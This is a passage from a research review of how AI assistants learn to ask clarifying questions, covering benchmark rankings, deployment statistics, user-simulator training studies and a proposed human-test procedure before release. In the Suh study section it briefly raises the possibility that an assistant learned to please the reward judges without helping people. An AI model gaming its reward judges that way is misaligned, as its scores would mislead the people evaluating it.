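| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 61.3 ± 5.3 |
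| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 ± 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 ± 5.6 |

The ranking's score column has no label, but the values for older models fit success rates in percent, not Ask-F1. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex scores 4.3 in the ranking, and in the paper its success rate was 4% and its Ask-F1 was 28%. Opus 4.6 scores higher in the ranking than in the paper (38% against 24%), so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The best score in the ranking is about twice that of Opus 4.6, and the top three scores are too close to put those models in order.

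The best models now succeed about as often as the spring models did with full information, so most of the original gap has closed. However, success rates don't penalize extra questions. An agent could reach 80% by asking four good questions per task or forty of mixed quality. To show that the newer models are better calibrated, we would also need their precision and how often they ask questions on tasks that are missing no information.

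### The same models in different products

A model's tendency to ask also depends on its harness, the software that supplies its tools and instructions. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products for *HiL-Dynamics*, a follow-up from May. With default settings, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code solved 3%. The researchers then added another tool for asking and tuned the instructions, which raised Codex to 53% but Claude Code only to 15%.

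Codex responded mainly to orders to ask, including a warning that it would otherwise fail the task, and its questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code improved more when the researchers forbade it to rely on answers implied by the existing code. That instruction suits a benchmark whose gaps can't be resolved from the code, but it would produce unnecessary questions in ordinary work, where the code often contains the answer. Even with tuned instructions, every product was still weakest at finding the gaps.

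### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers about 500,000 Claude Code sessions, has the best figures from real use. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary of the results by the software company Cosmic, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

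Anthropic interprets the increase as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The increase could also be due to task length, because complex tasks usually take more steps, and an agent that asked at random steps would therefore ask more often on them. Product features such as Claude Code's planning mode may also contribute.

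In a sample of completed turns, Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather test results or diagnostic information in 21%, and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in only 13%. When people interrupted Claude, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Claude could perhaps have asked for some of this, but the data can't show how much, because nobody measured what would have happened if it had. Claude also classified the sessions itself, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them to check its classifications.

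### The human work behind the scores

People still decide what counts as a missing fact. In HiL-Bench, they wrote every missing fact and its resolution, and the five or six rounds of review amount to 1,500–1,800 task checks. If each check took an hour, the review would take less than a fifth of the 10,400 hours estimated earlier for a single training run with people as users. The same tasks can be reused to test many systems, and the current ranking covers 41.

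Automation saves the most where every new model adds more questions to answer. At Opus 4.6's rate of about 4.6 questions per task, three attempts at 300 tasks produce about 4,100 questions, and Llama answers them all. People checked a sample of its judgements. Two annotators labelled each question, and a third settled disagreements. The judge that sorted the failed runs had a weaker check. Its results closely matched when it repeated the work, which shows consistency but not accuracy, and the researchers reviewed random samples until they saw no systematic disagreement.

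As with the training rewards, none of these tests measures what a question costs the person who has to answer it.

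## Testing whether simulated training carries over to people

An assistant that does well with simulated users may have learned habits that work only on them. To find out, researchers have to let people use it after training. In 2026, two groups did this with assistants they had trained using the most common kind of simulated user, a general-purpose model told to act as a user. People got better results from one of the assistants, but did not prefer the other to its untrained version.

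### Recovering hidden details

Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant to ask about details missing from an image request and first tested it in simulation. They used 78 photo descriptions not seen in training, averaging about 8.6 hidden details each, and allowed one question per hidden detail. The untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details in its final description, and the trained one recovered 78.2%.

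Almost all of this gain came from the conversation. When neither version could ask questions, the trained assistant recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so training had not made the assistant better at guessing what people leave out.

The simulated user could also have given too much away. A judge model checked 667 of its answers to the trained assistant and found that the simulated user had volunteered only 1% of the hidden details it revealed. But the assistant had asked specifically for 18% of them, and for the other 81% it had named only a topic, such as the background. Nearly a third of the answers contained two or more hidden details, although the simulated user was told to give one at a time. The assistant had therefore learned to ask broad questions, which makes sense when the number of questions is limited and long answers aren't penalized.

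The researchers registered the design of the test with people in advance but later relaxed one time limit, which affected three participants. Each of the 76 participants completed six sessions, three with each version of the assistant, in random order. In each session, they looked at a target photo, wrote their own request, answered up to 15 questions and received one image at the end. A model converted texts and images into lists of numbers and scored how similar they were, with 1 for a perfect match. The last two rows of the table show how much the conversation raised this score compared with the participant's first request.

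| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The gains with the trained assistant were about twice as large, and participants answered fewer questions in less time. The advantage was clear in sessions with three to five answers and undetectable in those with none or one, which is what we would expect if the questions caused it. But the differences are small on this scale, and nobody asked the participants whether they could see them.

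Pranav and colleagues also report a larger advantage for the descriptions, 0.034 instead of 0.017, after adjusting for the number of questions answered. The adjusted figure is for sessions of equal length, but people stopped sooner with the trained assistant, so the unadjusted difference is closer to what a user would get.

The effect on the participants' workload is harder to judge. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and participants' answers were about 17 words longer. Participants may have stopped after fewer questions because they had said enough, as the researchers suspect, or because the questions were more tiring. The study did not measure how demanding the sessions felt. Some of the time saved may have been time spent waiting for the assistant to respond. The untrained assistant generated about 2,900 more tokens per session, mostly hidden reasoning, which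 would account for 29 of the 94 seconds saved at 100 tokens per second.

### What the simulation got wrong

Pranav and colleagues trained a second assistant with simulated users who could lose patience. If $B$ is the maximum number of questions and $p$ the number that the user is willing to answer, the chance that the user stops after $b$ questions or fewer is

$$\Pr(p\le b)=\left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

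With a maximum of eight questions, 35% of these users stop after four or fewer, and 18% answer all eight. The researchers expected this to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. They then tested both assistants with both kinds of user. In some tests the number of questions was fixed, and in others the assistant could stop at any point, with a limit of two questions per hidden detail. The next table gives the share of hidden details recovered. Some of its figures are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

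| Test | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of questions, patient user | 28% | 78% | 76% |
| Fixed number of questions, impatient user | 28% | 69% | 66% |
| Free to stop, patient user | 12% | 70% | 63% |
| Free to stop, impatient user | 13% | 62% | 58% |

Training with simulated impatient users gave no clear benefit, even when the users in the test were impatient too. It led to slightly worse results, but with only one training run of each kind, the difference could be chance. A likely weakness is that the simulated user's patience did not depend on the conversation. A user set to stop after three questions did so whether the questions were excellent or pointless. Real participants answered fewer questions when the assistant was better. The researchers suggest making patience depend on how much useful information the user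 has yet to give.

Both trained assistants also asked too few questions when they were free to stop. With a patient user, the first asked about 6.7 questions and the second about 3.8, while an average of 8.6 details were missing. Training had always fixed the number of questions, so neither assistant had practised stopping.

How serious this is depends on how much of a burden each question puts on the user. The first assistant's 6.7 questions raised recovery by about 8 percentage points each, and the 1.9 it didn't ask would have added about 4.5 points each. If all the missing details together are worth 1 to the user, stopping there was a mistake only if the burden of answering a question is less than about 0.045 on the same scale. The experiment assigned no value to this burden, so it can show that the assistant missed some details but not that it should have asked more questions.

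The test with people also could not show whether the assistant had learned when to ask, because it asked a question at every turn until the participant stopped it. The result is still good evidence that an assistant can learn from a simulated user what to ask people.

### Changing only the simulated user

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changed only the simulated user. Each copy went through about 100,000 simulated conversations on everyday topics. Two judge models, which knew the user's goal, scored each conversation from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, and the average was the reward.

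The simplest simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter model given a goal and told to act like a person, for example by not giving too much detail. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same model to predict what real users would write next in 268,636 WildChat conversations. Those users had written their messages for their own purposes, so this human input required no new labour.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each participant saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. A tie counts as half a win in the table.

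| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-player against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator against trained with the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-player had no measurable benefit for people, while training with the fine-tuned simulator had a modest but clear one. This result is about general helpfulness, since participants mostly explained their choices by the length, structure and tone of the replies. Participants also compared single replies, which puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage. An assistant that had learned to ask good questions might have done better if participants had judged whole conversations.

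The role-player in this test was also the weakest version. It invented the user's first message, while the fine-tuned simulator started from a real one. Suh and colleagues trained more assistants with improved role-players but did not test these with people. They compared all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which judge models check the assistant's next reply against a list of requirements. The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 55.4% of comparisons against the untrained assistant. Using real first messages raised this to 59.9%, and adding varied personalities, such as an impatient user, raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator reached 68.4%. Better role-playing closed almost half the gap between the basic role-player and the fine-tuned simulator on this benchmark, and it might have closed some of the gap in the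 test with people.

Using a larger model to play the user did not close the rest of the gap. Newer role-playing models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave win rates of 60.0% and 63.3%, too close to 61.3% to show an effect of size. Fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. Almost all of the improvement with size came from the largest simulator, but even the smallest did better than the 32-billion-parameter role-playing model.

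### A test with other simulators

Tests with people are slow, so Suh and colleagues also looked for a faster way to spot training that might not carry over to people. They tested each assistant with simulated users that were not part of its training, including a second fine-tuned simulator built from a separate set of conversations. The scores are the judges' helpfulness ratings, from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
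|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants looked equally good when tested with the role-player. With the fine-tuned simulators, one scored nearly 10 points higher, and the gap widened in longer conversations. The people preferred that assistant too, so testing with an unfamiliar simulator is a useful way to rank assistants.

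Testing with simulated users is much less reliable as a measure of how much an assistant has improved. Even with the fine-tuned simulators, the assistant trained with the role-player scored 12 points above the untrained one, but people chose each about equally often. The scores came from the same judges that supplied the reward during training, so the assistant may have learned to write what those judges rate highly.

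Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user. It wrote single replies to real conversations from WildChat, and the same judges scored them. On WildBench, this assistant won 57–63% of comparisons against those trained with role-players and 49.3% against the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests single replies to real conversations. Still, a poor simulated user may be worse than none if the aim is general helpfulness rather than asking good questions.

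### An earlier success with a role-player

A third study provides some evidence that role-players can work for more than factual questions. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to work with users on documents, code and mathematics, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. They scored each reply by simulating the next few turns and measuring the outcome. The reward combined the quality of the final result with a judge's rating of how interactive the assistant was, and subtracted up to 1 point for the amount of text the user had to read and write. For documents, quality meant how closely the result matched an existing article that the assistant had not seen.

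In the study, 201 people each wrote a document over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the same model with a prompt that encouraged questions, or the trained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the untrained one. Participants using the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those using the untrained model and 15.6% less than those using the prompted one, which implies that the prompt alone made sessions about 6% longer.

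Participants rated documents from the trained model 8.50 out of 10 on average. Of the people who used it, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. These percentages are consistent with groups of about 60 people, so the margin of error is about as large as the 18-point difference itself. The direction is encouraging, but the study is too small to establish the size of the effect.

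In the comments, one participant said that the prompted assistant asked "the same questions over and over", and another complained that the trained one asked for information they had already given. Others liked that it made them think of things they had not considered, which a simulated user with a fixed goal could hardly have rewarded.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether asking carried over from coding to questions about short stories. The assistant they had trained on coding asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions and 27.7% of clear ones, compared with 16.3% and 9.6% before training. The difference between the two rates rose from about 7 points to 25, so the assistant had become more selective, but it also asked more unnecessary questions.

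### Why the results differ

Nobody has tested why a role-playing simulator worked in two of these studies and failed in the third. The studies used different assistants, tasks and measures, so any explanation is provisional.

One possible explanation is that the image task gave people a fixed target, a photo they could look at throughout, whereas someone writing a personal statement may change their mind about what they want. On WildBench, Suh and colleagues found the largest difference between the two simulators in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where there is usually a correct answer. This is consistent with the explanation, but neither simulator improved accuracy in calculation or code, so a better simulator had little to add. The *CollabLLM* result counts against the explanation, because its participants also wrote open-ended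 documents and preferred the trained assistant.

The kind of conversation may also matter. In the image task, the simulated user only had to find a fact in a description and repeat it, which a general-purpose model does well. In open conversation, the simulated user also has to decide what to say next, what to object to and when to leave, and its behavior differs more from people's. But GPT-4o-mini had to do all this in *CollabLLM*, so the kind of conversation can't be the whole explanation either.

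Of the differences between the three studies, the choice of reward best fits their results. Pranav and colleagues counted recovered details, and Wu and colleagues compared the document with a real article. Polite or impressive wording does little to raise either score. Suh and colleagues relied entirely on judges' ratings of helpfulness, which an assistant can raise by improving its style. However, training with the same judges produced a better assistant when the simulated user was fine-tuned, so the ratings alone do not explain the failure. Perhaps an undemanding user and a judge's rating cause problems mainly when used together, because neither exposes replies that look good but don't help.

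A direct test would train four assistants on the same writing tasks. Two would practise with a role-player and two with a fine-tuned simulator. In each pair, one would be rewarded for meeting a hidden list of requirements and the other according to a judge's rating. If people preferred both assistants trained on the list, the reward would be the more likely cause of their preference, whereas if they preferred both trained with the fine-tuned simulator, the more likely cause would be the simulated user. Fine-tuned simulators could also take over some of the judging. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes one that evaluates the assistant at every turn from the user's point of view.

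### Resemblance and usefulness

The fine-tuned simulator succeeded, but in the customer-service comparison by Zhou and colleagues, UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned in much the same way, resembled people less than the best prompted models did. The two results are compatible because they come from different tasks. UserLM-8B learned from ordinary chats and probably had trouble following the detailed instructions in the customer-service test. Suh and colleagues expect their simulator to struggle with such long instructions too, and have not applied it to customer service.

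On ordinary chats, their fine-tuned simulator was closer to real users than the role-players were on six of nine measures, including message length, typing errors and meaning. The results for word length, capital letters and grammar were inconclusive. The largest difference was in ending the conversation. The role-players almost never left, while the fine-tuned simulator usually stopped when the real user had. This is especially important for clarification, because an assistant faces little pressure to limit its questions if its users never leave.

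Simulators that matched real users in meaning, message length and when they stopped tended to produce better assistants, but matching word length or capital letters made no visible difference. The comparison included fewer than ten simulators, so this is only a rough guide. A combined score such as the User-Sim Index can hide the property that matters for a particular assistant, because it gives a customer's politeness the same weight as how they share information.

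Phan and colleagues recommend evaluating simulated users on both how closely they resemble real people and how well assistants trained with them perform. The advantage of training with their own simulator held across eight environments, but the assistants were tested only with other simulated users.

### A procedure for the final check

Testing with people takes far less human time than using people throughout training. The 76 participants in the image study spent a median of 53 minutes each, or about 67 hours in total. That is less than 1% of the 10,400 hours estimated for a training run with people as users. The procedure below combines features of the published studies with new calculations.

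The test should compare the new assistant with the version that users already have, and ideally also with that version plus a prompt that encourages questions. The prompted version lets a team check whether training achieved anything that a sentence of instructions would not. Each participant should finish whole tasks with both assistants, in random order, and then say which they would rather use. The tasks should include both complete and incomplete requests, and the assistant must be free to stop asking questions. Otherwise, the test can't measure how well it chooses when to ask.

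Zhou and colleagues advise choosing a small set of easy and hard tasks that covers each domain, then checking whether the ranking from simulation still holds with people. Some tasks should come from the participants themselves, because people working from a card or a photo already know what they want.

Participants also need a reason to care about the result without learning what the test is for. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how clarifying questions affect people, told participants that careful answers would earn a bonus but did not mention errors in the instructions. It excluded eight of the 188 people who finished because they failed the attention checks, leaving 90 in each of two conditions.

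**Sample size.** If $d$ is how far the true win rate lies from 50%, the number of independent choices needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.4}{d}\right)^2$$

Detecting a win rate of 58%, like the one in the study by Suh and colleagues, takes about 310 choices, and detecting one of 55% takes nearly 800. These numbers are higher when each person makes several choices, because those choices are not independent. Assuming three choices per person with a correlation of 0.2, the number needed rises by 40%, so detecting a 58% win rate takes about 145 people. At the average pace of the image study, a test with 150 people completing six tasks each would take about 120 hours and cost roughly $1,500 in wages at $12 an hour. Specialist users would cost more.

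To measure the burden on participants, the team should record the number of questions, the words read and written, and the time spent, excluding time waiting for the assistant. The number of questions alone is not enough, because the image study reduced it while making each question longer. To measure how the work feels, the team could follow *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a study of people teaching preferences to a robot. Participants rated six statements after each task, completed the NASA Task Load Index (a standard workload questionnaire) after each condition, and ranked the conditions at the end.

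To weigh this burden against the result, the team can estimate a cost $c$ per question from participants' choices between questions and guesses. The net value of a session is then

$$N=S-cQ$$

where $S$ is the quality of the result from 0 to 1 and $Q$ the number of questions. Suppose training raises $S$ from 0.70 to 0.78 but also raises the average number of questions from one to two. If $c$ is 0.05, the net value rises from 0.65 to 0.68. If $c$ is 0.1, it falls from 0.60 to 0.58, and users would have been better off with the old assistant.

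**When to stop the release.** The team should set the limits before seeing any results. Any of the following should hold back the new version:

- The confidence interval for its win rate against the current version includes 50% or lies below it. This rule would have stopped the assistant trained with the role-player, whose interval began at 46.5%, and passed the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, at 54.3%.
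- The net value falls, or participants report a clearly higher workload without getting better results.
- It asks about complete requests more often than the agreed limit. If each of 150 people gives it one complete request and it asks about 10% of them, the margin of error is about 5 points.
- It causes serious harm by guessing where the current version would have asked, for example by deleting the wrong files. One case is enough to stop and investigate.

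If people and simulation disagree, the simulated user needs correcting before the next training run. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) shows one way to find the fault. It replayed programmers' recorded sessions with a simulated version of each programmer, and the real programmers then marked every simulated reply as "Sounds like me", "Partly" or "Not like me". The analysis covers only 16 people, but the method can identify which replies a real user would not have given. A team should correct its simulator with different conversations from those it uses for the next test, as Zhou and colleagues also recommend.

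A check of this size can miss rare failures. With 150 people and three tasks each, the new assistant completes 450 sessions. If none ends in serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 150, so the team has to keep watching for serious harm after release.
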